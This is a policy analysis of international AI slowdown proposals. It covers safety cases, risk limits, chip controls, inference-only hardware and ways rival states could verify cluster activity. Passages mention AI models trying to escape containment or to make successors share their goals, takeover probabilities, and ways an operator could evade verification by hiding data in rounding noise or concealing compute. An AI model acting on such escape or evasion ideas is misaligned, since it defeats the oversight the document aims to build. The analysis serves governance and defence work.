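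AI would be harder to manage in this way. The WHO committee reviews a small number of projects on a virus that scientists understand fairly well, whereas a frontier company runs experiments constantly and each new model may have abilities nobody has seen before. Hardly anyone loses money when the committee turns down a smallpox study, but holding back an AI model could cost a company billions and affect the balance of power between countries. The smallpox arrangement shows only that rivals can accept outside review of research they have little reason to expand.

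### Deciding when to advance

Before the two governments raise Plan A's capability ceiling, they need to decide whether the next level is safe, and they would use safety cases to do so.

A safety case consists of a main claim, the smaller claims that support it and the evidence for each. For the models that Astral Codex Ten describes, the main claim would be that a model can't cause a catastrophe even if it tries to. Supporting claims might be that the model can't copy its weights out of the data centre, and that AI systems from other companies and countries monitor everything it does and alert people to anything suspicious. For evidence, security teams could try to break the containment, and researchers could build deliberately misaligned models and measure whether their hacking and persuasion skills come close to what an escape would require. The case fails if any necessary part fails.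 It would also fail for a superintelligence, which no data centre could be expected to contain, so developers would eventually need good evidence about a model's goals.

Someone other than the developer has to judge the case. Hastings-Woodhouse would have the national project's risk-monitoring team, working separately from the people who manage the risks, estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint. The AI Futures Project would give several outside assessors the same access as a company's employees. Each would estimate the risk of the company's operations over a coming period, and the regulator would compare a weighted average of their estimates with a legal limit.

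A limit on risk gives companies better incentives than a limit on speed. If a company catches its model trying to make the next one share its goals, slowing down is less useful than withdrawing the model until there is a remedy. A risk limit encourages the company to do that, and to choose safer designs even when they cost more. But it depends heavily on the assessors' judgement, and bias in such a judgement is hard to prove. Companies will press assessors for low estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it dislikes.

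In an example for American regulation, the project supposes that AI progressing at full speed would take 1.5 years to go from automating all coding to beating top experts at virtually every cognitive task, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Safety cases might reduce that chance to around 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. With three frontier companies, the project puts the average risk at roughly 1% per company per month.

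The project doesn't show its arithmetic, but its rounded figure is right. If each company has a 99% chance of getting through a month safely, and the risks are independent, the chance that all three get through 17 months is 0.99^51, or about 60%, which leaves a 40% chance of takeover. Over the full 18 months, the chance of takeover is 42%.

However, the transition would take 18 months at full speed, and the regulation is supposed to slow it down. If it added a year, three companies would run for 30 months, and a risk of 1% a month each would compound to about 60%. To keep the total at 40%, the limit would have to fall to just under 0.6% a month. The total also depends on whether the companies' risks are independent. If all three would fail together or not at all, 1% a month would add up to only 17% over 18 months.

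Even 1% is an enormous risk to allow, and the project points out that American aviation rules permit only a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. To keep the total risk at 10% over 18 months, each company could take only about a 0.2% risk each month. Assessors probably could not tell 0.2% from 1%, because they have no record of past takeovers to learn from. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, already publishes risk assessments with the companies' cooperation, but its report does not include the quantitative estimates this system would need. A numerical limit would at least force assessors to state how worried they are and let others compare their answers.

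### When the two governments disagree

The critic who called the AI Futures Project's Plan A a contest of power also considers it incomplete. The critic argues that it explains at length how governments would see each other's computing, and how each could destroy the other's chips if the agreement collapsed, but contains almost nothing on how they would settle a dispute before that point. The World Trade Organization's dispute system is meant to produce different results from a contest of strength. Governments would want a similar system before they gave a rival the power to cripple their economy.

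The critic suspects that the procedure is missing because any version that suits Washington will tend to be unacceptable to Beijing. Two parties have no tiebreaker, and neither is likely to give other countries the deciding vote. Without a procedure, there is also little reason to expect the governments to decide as wisely as they do in the scenario. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on national security law, that the story assumes the government does what the project recommends. That assumption is reasonable in a recommendation, but it leaves open what the institution would do with less agreeable people in charge.

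One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, had deliberately chosen little, and would gladly adopt a better design if someone proposed one. The critic responded that the lack of structure would discourage governments from signing. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch, whereas the evidence of a dangerous AI project might be a group of experts who disagree.

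Governments might refuse to sign Plan A even if it would be better than no agreement. If they did sign, some disputes would have a natural default. For example, if both governments must consent to a higher ceiling, the current one stays in place until they do. But research under Plan A continues unless someone bans it, so in a dispute over a new training method, the government that wants to proceed has the advantage. Similarly, the United States and Russia have kept their stocks of smallpox virus throughout a three-decade dispute over destroying them. A treaty could reverse the default for certain methods by suspending work on them for a fixed period while the two governments negotiate, but they would first have to agree on which methods to include.

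### Who could abuse the system

A single laboratory with the world's most capable AI would be an obvious target for anyone who wanted to seize power. Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies partly because each member would fear the others and insist on checks, though the coalition's American majority weakens this protection. A national project would have fewer outside checks, and Hastings-Woodhouse wants any such project to prepare for insiders trying to seize power.

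Plan A would spread capable models across many companies and countries. Public training records would also make it much harder for a company to give its AI a secret loyalty to its owners, because outsiders could follow each step that shaped the model's behaviour. Governments would also find it much harder to build in secret loyalties, unless the United States and China colluded to hide something.

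The system for monitoring compute could itself enable mass surveillance. The critic in the AI Futures Project's discussion said that Plan A would allow only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide to serve consumers under a guarantee that nobody stores their conversations. Another 100 million would offer partial protection and up to 100 billion would offer none, so full privacy would apply to about a millionth of the total. If most of the economy and political life ran on AI, governments with access to this computing could watch nearly everything. An author replied that the plan would still work if a much larger share of compute had full privacy protection, and that most alternatives would make surveillance worse. Another participant doubted that such protections would last, since governments able to carry out Plan A could agree on a version without them.

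### Publishing all AI research

The AI Futures Project proposes to check both companies and governments by making nearly all AI research public, including code and algorithms. Under this policy, which it calls total research transparency, weights, much of the training data and a few other things would stay secret. Companies would gain less from their discoveries because competitors could copy them, as with published safety research. Many more researchers could work on alignment with the latest models, and courts and legislatures could judge for themselves whether a regulator was treating companies fairly.

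In the blog Planned Obsolescence, an evaluator at METR describes the difficulty of assessing AI companies under present conditions. The evaluators had to justify in advance why each question mattered to the risk of misalignment, and couldn't just ask a company to describe its training in detail. A friend of the evaluator compared the process to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking whether anyone knows of an unlocked door. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss everything the companies had shared, and when more people joined the discussion, they raised a series of new considerations. In a separate exercise, one employee spent three weeks testing a company's defences and had to hide his progress from his own manager.

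The same blog post acknowledges that total transparency would destroy extremely valuable intellectual property and give away much of the American lead over China. Hidden projects would also benefit from the published research. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a largely favourable review, calls transparency a great goal if governments can suppress such projects, but its author has become more nervous about whether they can. Publication also cannot be reversed if the information later becomes dangerous. Scientists published the smallpox virus's complete genome in the 1990s, when nobody could build a virus of that size from its sequence. In 2017 a Canadian team revealed that it had built horsepox, a close relative, from DNA ordered by mail.

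The *AI 2040 transparency plan* considers two arrangements more secretive than full transparency. In one, researchers and auditors work inside a secure site and may go home, while the public gets edited reports. In the other, they can't leave or send any information out. The AI Futures Project estimates that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under full transparency, 47% if people could come and go, and 14% if they could not. These are very rough guesses by people who say they are not security experts. But letting researchers go home would plausibly cause much of the leakage, because they can remember a good idea. Confining them would protect more secrets but leave outsiders dependent on the auditors inside. The AI Futures Project considers bad regulation a bigger danger than hidden projects, so it prefers openness with limits on the discovery of new algorithms.

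By contrast, the critic who wants to restrict publication proposes, in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, that only researchers with a security clearance should have access to advanced AI knowledge. Investigators would check whether the researchers lived stable lives, held extreme political views or were vulnerable to blackmail, and the researchers would sign a statement that passing on the knowledge is a serious crime. Chinese officials and scientists would be permanently present in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones. Research would slow drastically, which the critic regards as most of the benefit.

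Both governments could still secretly use any efficient method for building superintelligence that researchers discovered. The participant who raised this problem thought the agreement could survive only if each government feared misaligned AI enough to refuse to run such a system even while its rival might be running one. That requires far more conviction than signing a treaty that both sides can check. The critic conceded that the discovery would still be very bad, putting the chance of human extinction within three years at 95%, but thought that publishing it would be worse and that any delay was worth having. Secrecy would keep the method from everyone except the two governments, but those governments have the most chips to run it on.

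## How would limits on chips and training hold back development elsewhere?

A secure research cluster slows AI down only if people can't do the same work somewhere else. Frontier training needs many specialised chips, so the proposals mostly focus on controlling them. Governments would take control of new production, find the chips already sold, move them into declared data centres and limit what each site can run. Production comes first because a census of existing chips would soon be out of date if factories kept shipping new ones to unknown buyers.

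### Control of new chips

AI chips pass through several bottlenecks before they reach a data centre. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins a processor to its fast memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make. Inspectors at these sites could count the chips and let them leave only for licensed buyers. If inspectors could not track a factory's output, it would have to stop production, and in the worst case governments could halt all production.

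A secret chip factory would be hard to build. One of ASML's chipmaking machines takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes to ship, and its mirrors come from a single German firm, Zeiss, according to Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. *How to Catch a GPU* considers secret production of frontier chips infeasible today. If dangerous training came to need much less compute, inspectors would also have to track the equipment for older, simpler factories.

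China has come closest to building its own chip supply chain, but it still depends on foreign parts. The research group Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it can't get enough fast memory. If China left an agreement tomorrow, it could add chips only slowly, though that might not be true in ten years. *The Closing Window* (2026), which studies how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, warns that tracking would become substantially harder if production spread to more companies or if someone found a way to make AI chips without today's enormous factories.

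Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that continued for two years without controls, today's chips would make up only about 9% of total capacity. Controlling chip factories early therefore matters more than finding every old chip. It is also easier, according to *The Closing Window*.

### Finding the chips already sold

The AI Futures Project reaches its figure of 98.5% by assuming that investigators can find the large data centres, which hold most chips, by their size and electricity use, and trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Astral Codex Ten, which describes the method, considers this only slightly harder than controlling production. The project's 80% confidence interval is wide, and at its optimistic end only about 0.1% of the world's compute escapes monitoring.

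The records are probably good. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, points out in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that a business that buys $10 million of computers will almost certainly report them to the tax authorities, because otherwise it would lose a large deduction. The records are also recent, since at the growth rate above, about 70% of the world's AI computing capacity is less than a year old and about 90% is less than two years old.

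But the estimate assumes that governments can make companies disclose their records, that the records are accurate, and that chips are still where the last recorded buyer put them. It also requires a reliable total, since governments can't calculate what share of chips they have found without knowing how many exist. Chip companies mostly do not disclose exact sales, so Epoch AI's totals are estimates, often with significant uncertainty. Public information about the data centres themselves is worse. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes a dataset of more than 500 systems, compiled from public sources, and estimates that the dataset covers only 10–20% of those in existence.

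Smuggling would make it harder to account for the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in violation of American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, is about 3% of the world's stock. In that case, even if investigators found all the chips that weren't smuggled, they would still have to find half of the smuggled ones to account for 98.5% of the stock. If smugglers had brought in 1.6 million, investigators would have to find about four-fifths of them.

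For Washington, though, the important figure is the share of China's chips it can locate, and Astral Codex Ten also applies the 98.5% to China alone. Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's compute. To leave only 1.5% of the Chinese total unaccounted for, investigators would have to find more than 95% of the smuggled chips, even though sellers falsified the paperwork. The chips still missing would amount to about 30,000 H100-equivalents. With servers and cooling, they might draw 40 megawatts, which is noticeable at one site but much less so if the owner divides the chips among several ordinary data centres.

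The estimate could still be right despite the smuggling. Smuggled chips are expensive and need housing and power, and a Chinese government that had signed the agreement could order their owners to declare them. The chips smuggled by 2025 will also be a much smaller share of the total in a few years, unless smuggling grows as fast as the industry. But customer records are least informative about the chips that a cheating state could hide most easily, so a high figure for China depends on other evidence.

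Scher and colleagues would add mandatory reporting, intelligence agencies, monitoring of electricity use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Governments already use some of these tools. American authorities have secretly put location trackers in some shipments of Dell and Super Micro servers to catch illegal diversions to China, according to OODA Loop, a security news site. But trackers can only help with future shipments, and a buyer who expects one can look for it.

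### Moving chips into declared data centres

Inspectors can't monitor chips scattered across thousands of buildings. A million H100-equivalents in groups of sixteen would make 62,500 clusters to check, while the same chips would fit into ten data centres of 100,000 each. Plan A and the MIRI agreement would therefore gather existing chips at monitored sites. Under Plan A, auditors at the factories would also make sure new chips went to these sites.

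Other countries would also have to accept the limits, or companies could move to countries without them. Plan A would offer these countries data centres on their own territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth the systems produce. Scher and colleagues propose offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and imposing sanctions on countries that still refuse. They think a US–China agreement that did not bind other countries would fail within a couple of years, once the next-closest developer caught up.

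Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that Plan A's chip controls need not touch phones, laptops or games consoles, because a frontier model requires a large number of data-centre chips. Groups that train models over the internet on scattered computers have reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale. Some critics have compared the controls to an Orwellian dystopia. The article's argument answers the worry about people's own devices, at least while training needs so many chips, but it doesn't settle the dispute over private conversations in the monitored data centres.

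### The thresholds in the MIRI agreement

The MIRI agreement would require owners to register any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, about as many as two standard servers hold. It would also require monitoring of training runs above 10^22 FLOP and ban new runs above 10^24 FLOP.

Suppose that a chip can perform 10^15 operations per second and that a training run uses half of this, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Sixteen chips then perform 8 × 10^15 operations per second. They reach 10^22 FLOP after 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks, and 10^24 after a hundred times as long, which is about four years. (Scher and colleagues' figure of one week for 10^22 corresponds to chips running twice as fast, as H100s can when they calculate with less precise numbers. The second figure would then be two years.) The same assumptions give these times for larger clusters:

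| Chips | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 weeks | 4 years |
| 1,000 | 6 hours | 23 days |
| 100,000 | 3 minutes | 6 hours |

The owner of a cluster just small enough to escape registration could therefore break the monitoring rule in two weeks, perhaps without anyone noticing, but would need years to do a run that the agreement prohibits outright. For a large data centre, registration alone achieves very little. Its owner could pass the upper limit in an afternoon, so inspectors also have to know what the chips are doing. (The next section covers those checks. Ways to join small clusters together come later, with other forms of cheating.)

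One objection is that a training limit of 10^24 FLOP is too low. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that much compute, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times. Both models have been widely used without a catastrophe, yet the agreement would forbid a university from training a new model with a third as much compute as either.

Scher and colleagues reply that nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and that a limit set too high could do enormous harm, while members can always raise one that proves too low. They also expect models trained with 10^24 FLOP to be more capable, potentially much more, by the time an agreement takes effect. They cite an estimate that compute requirements fall threefold each year, and at that rate a fourfold cut would take about 15 months. If that rate holds, a skilled team could already train a model equal to DeepSeek's R1, released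 in January 2025, within the limit.

The rule is therefore less strict than it looks. This is a good answer for governments that want a halt, but those that want AI to advance slowly would still have to choose a higher limit without knowing whether it is safe.

### Altering clusters so that they can't train

During a slowdown, most chips would run existing models for customers. Governments would have less to check if those chips were physically bad at training.

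Training requires groups of chips to exchange much more data than inference does. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that in each step of training, thousands of chips work in parallel on different examples but must share their results before the next step can begin. Each group of chips shares a list of proposed changes to the model's weights, which can be as large as the model itself. In inference, a group of chips that holds the whole model can answer a question without exchanging data with other groups. It only has to receive the question and send the answer, and a page of text is a few thousand bytes.

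The AI Futures Project would alter existing data centres to exploit this difference. Technicians would remove the fast network that connects racks of chips. Because the ordinary network that carries questions and answers is also fast, they would limit its speed too. Suppose each rack may send 10 megabytes per second and the model has a trillion weights, with one byte for the proposed change to each weight. A rack would need about 28 hours to send a full set of changes. If a normal training step takes ten seconds, this makes training about 10,000 times slower.

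Someone determined to train could let each rack work on its own copy of the model for a while and then exchange compressed changes. If the racks trained for five minutes at a time and compressed each exchange to 30 gigabytes, sending it would take 50 minutes. Training would be only about 11 times slower than normal, assuming the copies learned as well as a single model. A run that normally takes five months would take more than four years. Nobody has published a frontier-scale run of this kind, so the true slowdown is uncertain, and better compression would reduce it. A lower speed limit would increase the slowdown, but it could also restrict customers who generate video, because they need far more bandwidth than those who exchange text.

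Governments could alter clusters in this way fairly soon because the change needs no new chips. But an owner who expelled the inspectors could put the network back.

### Chips made only for inference

A more permanent approach is to stop making chips that can be used for training. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper proposing what they call a hardwired pause, which would last about ten years. Factories would make inference-only chips instead. Owners would register their old chips and configure them to make training difficult, then phase them out as the new ones arrived. Fithian and the Berkeley philosopher Wesley Holliday, who both worked on the paper, explained the plan to Nautilus. They assume that the United States and China both want to pause, provided each can confirm that the other is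 doing so.

Holliday says the chips would restrict operations that training requires. Inference and training both pass an input through the model to get an output, but training then works backwards through the network to calculate how each weight contributed to the error, and updates the weights. The backward calculation requires storing many intermediate results. A designer could leave out the circuits and memory that make this calculation efficient, prevent the chip from changing its own weights, or restrict its connections to other chips. Holliday adds that the chips could accept only approved models that had met safety standards.

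The strictest version builds a model's weights into the silicon. According to *Hardwired*, an article about the Toronto startup Taalas, the company's HC1 chip permanently contains Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. By the company's figures, the chip produces about 17,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per second for each user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200, and draws about 200 watts. No software can make this chip train a new frontier model. But Llama 3.1 8B has only 8 billion weights, and at the same density a model with a trillion weights would need about 125 such chips.

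Companies have had little reason to buy chips like this, because a new model can make them obsolete within months. Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen argue in Mint that a pause would remove that problem. The market may be moving towards specialised inference chips anyway. According to Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, a standard AI chip uses less than 10% of its arithmetic capacity while generating text, because this work mainly needs memory. Chips with more memory and less arithmetic capacity would save customers money.

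However, a chip that is good at inference isn't necessarily bad at training. If it has a tenth of a training chip's arithmetic capacity, an owner may be able to compensate by using ten times as many. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that users could probably repurpose some existing inference chips for training easily, and that someone has already trained on Amazon's Inferentia. Other designs may be unsuitable for training because they perform operations in a fixed order. The paper rates inference-only manufacturing as moderately feasible and expects it to take one to four years, but warns that people would put substantial effort into getting around the restrictions.

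A developer could try to get around these limits by training without the backward calculation. This involves making small random changes to the weights, running the model on some tasks, and keeping the changes that improve its score. The method uses only inference, but each run provides much less information, so training a frontier model from scratch would probably be too slow to be practical. Modest improvements to an existing model are more plausible. Even the HC1, whose main weights are fixed, has some memory for adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust the model's behaviour. It could therefore run a slightly altered model, and regulators would have to decide whether to allow adapters.

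The plan doesn't depend on stopping every small experiment. Fithian says that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months, and that the whole of China has less hardware than OpenAI. Anyone cheating to advance the frontier would have to divert a huge number of chips from profitable work and hide the diversion for months. The limits would be weakest in the first few years, when the world still had millions of chips that could be used for training and factories were only beginning to replace them. In Mint, Eichengreen and his co-authors acknowledge that the pause might not last without a sufficiently complete census of those chips. They also warn that companies with approved models could become privileged monopolists unless regulators prevented it.

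Inference-only chips would still allow some AI research, because models that can write code and design experiments do so through inference. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) therefore considers using software to examine requests to such models and their outputs. A state might develop better methods on a small secret cluster and then need its large, declared data centres for the final training run. If those data centres could only run inference, the state could not use its new methods at full scale.

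### The chips left for research

Eichengreen and his co-authors would allow internationally governed "scientific preserves", effectively secure research clusters, where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared and transparent work. If every other site could only run finished models, the chips in the preserves would limit how much legal research could be done.

Suppose governments keep 100,000 H100-equivalents for this purpose. On the assumptions used above, these chips could perform about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP a year, and a five-month run on all of them would use about 6.6 × 10^26 FLOP. If governments divided the chips equally among ten unconnected sites, the total would be the same, but the largest five-month run would be one-tenth the size. Governments could therefore set the amount of research and the size of the largest model separately. A preserve meant for alignment research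 might need many medium-sized experiments but no record-breaking training runs.

The supply of chips would also shrink. One participant in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks most AI chips break after about five years of use. If a fifth of the remaining chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, a stock of 100,000 would fall to about 33,000 in five years. Governments would then have to reopen a production line for training-capable chips, let research decline, or store spare chips, which a country could also seize.

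AI could keep advancing quickly even with a fixed or shrinking number of chips. If methods kept improving threefold a year while a fifth of the chips failed each year, the amount of training researchers could effectively do would still grow 2.4 times a year. This probably overstates the danger, since methods improved that quickly while the supply of chips was growing rapidly. One participant in the discussion believes that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. If that is even roughly right, limiting chips would also make methods improve more slowly, but nobody has tested by how much.

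### Letting compute grow or limiting it

Plan A lets the number of chips grow very large and aims to hold back algorithms, whereas the hardwired pause and the MIRI agreement limit the compute available for training.

The argument for compute growth is that a secret project could copy leaked methods but not chips. Suppose legal developers have 100 units of compute and a secret project has one. If the legal developers get ten times as many chips, they have 1,000 units and the secret project still has one. If they instead find methods that are ten times as efficient, and these leak, the secret project can also do ten times as much and is still only 100 times smaller. Legal developers make the same progress in both cases, but in the second the secret project is much closer to a dangerous system. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start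 of 2029 and a secret project has about 500,000.

This only works if governments can hold back algorithms. One critic imagines an Indian company that publishes a vague paper about training data that makes its AI more pleasant to use. Academics suspect that the data also makes the model smarter. The American regulator has 200 employees, some of them busy with complaints about an ocean data centre. By the time it contacts its Indian counterpart, companies in Europe and America have copied the technique. A month later, evidence appears that the technique makes models more inclined to scheme. The critic doubts that such a system could slow progress by more than a factor of two. He is more confident that governments can control chips, factories and lithography machines, because these are physical objects.

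He would have the United States, its allies and China destroy a large part of the existing chips, along with the factories and equipment for making new ones, and disperse the teams that know how to use the equipment. He guesses that the world would then need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train frontier models again, which would leave time to revive a failed agreement. One of Plan A's authors called this plausibly as good as Plan A or better. But he pointed out that a secret project with 100,000 chips, which would matter little strategically in a world full of AI data centres, might matter a great deal in a world without them.

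A less drastic alternative, which another participant calls Plan A*, would keep the factories but heavily restrict the supply of compute. Algorithms would still improve, but more slowly. The proponent of Plan A* thinks it could often gain 15 to 30 years by itself, and one of Plan A's authors considers it competitive with the published plan.

The choice also affects who would sign. A freeze on compute would preserve today's distribution of chips, in which China is far behind. If compute grew, the two governments could negotiate over future shares, though China could also ask for a larger share of a fixed total. Under Plan A, chip makers could expect an enormous market after the initial pause, whereas dismantling their factories would destroy most of their value. The critic expects a severe stock-market crash in both cases, since investors wouldn't know whether the initial pause would end.

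Chip limits look easier to enforce, but Plan A's approach looks better against secret projects if it can be enforced at all. If governments let compute grow tenfold and failed to stop a tenfold improvement in methods, developers would have a hundred times as much effective compute, and only the capability ceiling would hold them back. Limiting compute would leave more room for such a failure. The AI Futures Project has not ruled out either approach. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (December 2026), Lifland recommended pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiating with China for a deal such as Plan A or Plan S.

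## How could rival states check what a cluster is running?

From the outside, a data centre running an approved experiment looks much like one training a forbidden model. Suppose China declares that a cluster spent last week on an approved experiment. American inspectors need to confirm that the cluster ran it, that the experiment obeyed the rules, and that the chips did nothing else. China wants them to do this without seeing its model weights, its code or its customers' messages.

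*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues from the research organisation RAND, divides the task in the same way and adds the question of whether the country has undeclared clusters, which has to be answered using the chip census. The paper considers only work that occupies thousands of chips for months. A state that intends to cheat will exploit the weakest check, so a perfect check of declared work achieves little if nobody measures the cluster's spare capacity.

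### Six ways to watch a cluster

Baker and colleagues describe six approaches that states could combine. One relies on security features inside the AI chips. With secure boot, a chip runs only approved system software, which could keep a signed log of the chip's work. Confidential computing protects data while a program uses it, so two parties can run an agreed test without seeing each other's secrets. These features offer the most direct view of a chip's activity, but inspectors would have to trust chips that a rival may have designed, made or tampered with. The features also have a poor security record. A graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module in 2020, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's versions. Engineers usually can't repair a flaw in the silicon, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

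Two other approaches use devices separate from the chips. Network taps copy the data that passes between machines, while sensors measure physical quantities such as power use. Technicians could add both to existing data centres, and both governments could examine a simple device more easily than an AI chip. But tapping the links between individual chips would require manufacturers to redesign some of their fastest hardware, and a tap further out captures less of the data. Power use is also an imprecise measure of computation. An AI chip may use from below 1% to around 90% of its arithmetic capacity, and a power meter can't easily show how much useful calculation the chip has done.

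The remaining three approaches are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies, all of which depend on people. Governments could start using these soon, and large AI projects have many potential sources. Meta, for example, listed 529 contributors to its Llama 3 models. To protect whistleblowers, the agreement could require relevant employees to make regular visits of equal length to an office that the inspecting state controls, so that the employer couldn't tell who had reported something. A government might still confine a violation to a small, loyal team, and this will get easier as AI takes over more of the engineering.

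Combining approaches helps most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose three checks each miss a violation 30% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three miss it 2.7% of the time, but if a single flaw causes all the failures, all three still miss it 30% of the time. A hidden flaw in a chip could falsify the chip's log without changing the reading on a separate power meter. To hide a violation, the government would then have to tamper with the meter too, and anyone it asked to help could become a whistleblower.

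### Logging the traffic and rerunning a sample

The most fully worked-out check is easiest to follow for a cluster that runs one approved model for customers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes sealing off the cluster so that all data must pass through a gateway. A device in the gateway calculates a hash, a short string that works like a fingerprint, for every incoming request and outgoing answer. Anyone who has the data can recalculate its hash, but nobody can practically recover the data from the hash or find other data that produces the same one.

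The gateway sends only the hashes to the inspecting state. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* explains that the operator keeps the data because it contains business secrets and customers' messages. A glass splitter divides the beam of light that carries the hashes, giving the operator its own copy so it can confirm that no secrets are leaving with them. Once the inspectors have the hashes, the operator can't rewrite its records without detection, because an altered record would no longer match its hash.

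Later, the inspectors choose some of the hashes at random, and the operator has to load the matching requests and answers, along with the model, into a separate secure cluster. This cluster recalculates the hashes to confirm that the records are the original ones, runs the model on the same requests and compares the new answers with the recorded ones. Both governments need to trust this cluster. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspecting state supply and run the machines, so that it can believe the result, while the operator controls everything that leaves the building and can limit the output to little more than "pass" or "fail". MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also proposes repeating the calculation on several different machines in case someone has tampered with one.

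The operator might try to smuggle out the results of forbidden work inside ordinary traffic. It could encode them in the arbitrary numbers that internet messages contain, or in the intervals between messages. To prevent this, the gateway would replace those numbers with random ones and release messages on a fixed schedule. If one government alone chose the random numbers, it could hide a message in them. Each government's device would therefore commit to a number before receiving the other's, and the gateway would combine the two.

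### Results that vary between runs

Rerunning an honestly reported computation can produce a slightly different result because computers round numbers as they add. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds that up to 101. An AI chip does an enormous number of such additions, and their order can change with the software, the type of chip, and the number of requests the chip processes together, known as the batch size. The differences are tiny, but occasionally one changes the next word of a model's answer.

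Inspectors could accept small differences, but a cheat could hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this would leave room for about 0.1 bits of hidden data per token. A cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, in which the cluster runs at full capacity and the cheat controls every answer.

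It may be possible to remove the differences. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, got identical results from repeated runs without slowing the model. Cankaya did this by keeping the type of chip, the model's weights, the division of work among chips, the software and the batch size the same. Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduced, bit for bit, a small language model's calculations on several types of Nvidia chip. The exceptions were some models with compressed weights, whose software added numbers in whatever order they arrived. If the operator records all these conditions, any mismatch is evidence of a false record or a fault.

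Rounding can help expose hidden work, because the rounding in the declared answers may change if the operator secretly adds a request to a batch. But in Cankaya's tests, batch size stopped affecting how the model processed a prompt once the prompt was longer than about 4,000 tokens. The Chinese company DeepSeek uses software whose results never depend on batch size, which makes reruns simpler but removes this clue. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require software that preserves it.

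### The chance of catching a false record

Suppose a cluster handles 10 million requests a day and inspectors rerun 3,200 of them, or about one in 3,100. If 0.1% of the records are false, each random pick has a 99.9% chance of being honest. The chance that all 3,200 are honest is 0.999^3200, or about 4%, so the inspectors have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record that day. With smaller amounts of cheating, they need longer:

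| False records per day | Share of all records | Chance of detection in one day | Chance in ten days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 96% | nearly 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 27% | 96% |
| 100 | 0.001% | 3% | 27% |
| 10 | 0.0001% | 0.3% | 3% |

The chance of catching a false record depends on the share of records that are false and the number inspectors rerun, not on the size of the cluster. If the cluster handled 100 million requests a day and 0.1% of the records were false, rerunning 3,200 would give inspectors a 96% chance of catching at least one. Cankaya's figures imply that about 30 server processors could rerun 3,200 requests of typical length each day using the slow software method, though he warns that it might take more.

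These odds assume that every false record fails when inspectors rerun it. Even then, sampling works well against bulk cheating but would probably miss a single message. One false record among 10 million would have a 0.03% chance of detection, and one message could carry a useful idea for a training method.

The gateway also can't detect work whose results stay inside the cluster. An operator could train a forbidden model and leave it there, and the gateway's records would still be accurate. Inspectors would need to compare the cluster's total computing, estimated from running time and power use, with the amount its declared work requires. The operator could try to explain the excess by declaring the same job twice or claiming to use inefficient software.

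Small errors in this accounting matter in a large cluster. If inspectors can account for only 95% of the computing in a cluster of 100,000 chips, the rest equals the work of 5,000 chips, which could reach the MIRI agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about five days at the speeds assumed earlier.

### Why research is harder to check

A cluster that serves customers runs the same few programs millions of times, so inspectors can keep a list of approved models and compare each sample with it. But researchers change their code constantly, and an experiment may be worth doing because nobody has run anything like it, so inspectors would have no earlier power readings to compare it with. Limits on the connections between chips don't help either. Experiments in MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* indicate that such limits can separate training from inference, but a research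 cluster has to be able to train models.

Inspectors can still rerun part of a training run. Developers regularly save copies of the unfinished model, so inspectors could pick two consecutive copies and repeat the training between them. Cankaya's exact method covers only inference, and training software is more likely to add numbers in an unpredictable order. But some training software fixes the order, and frontier developers already tend to prefer it.

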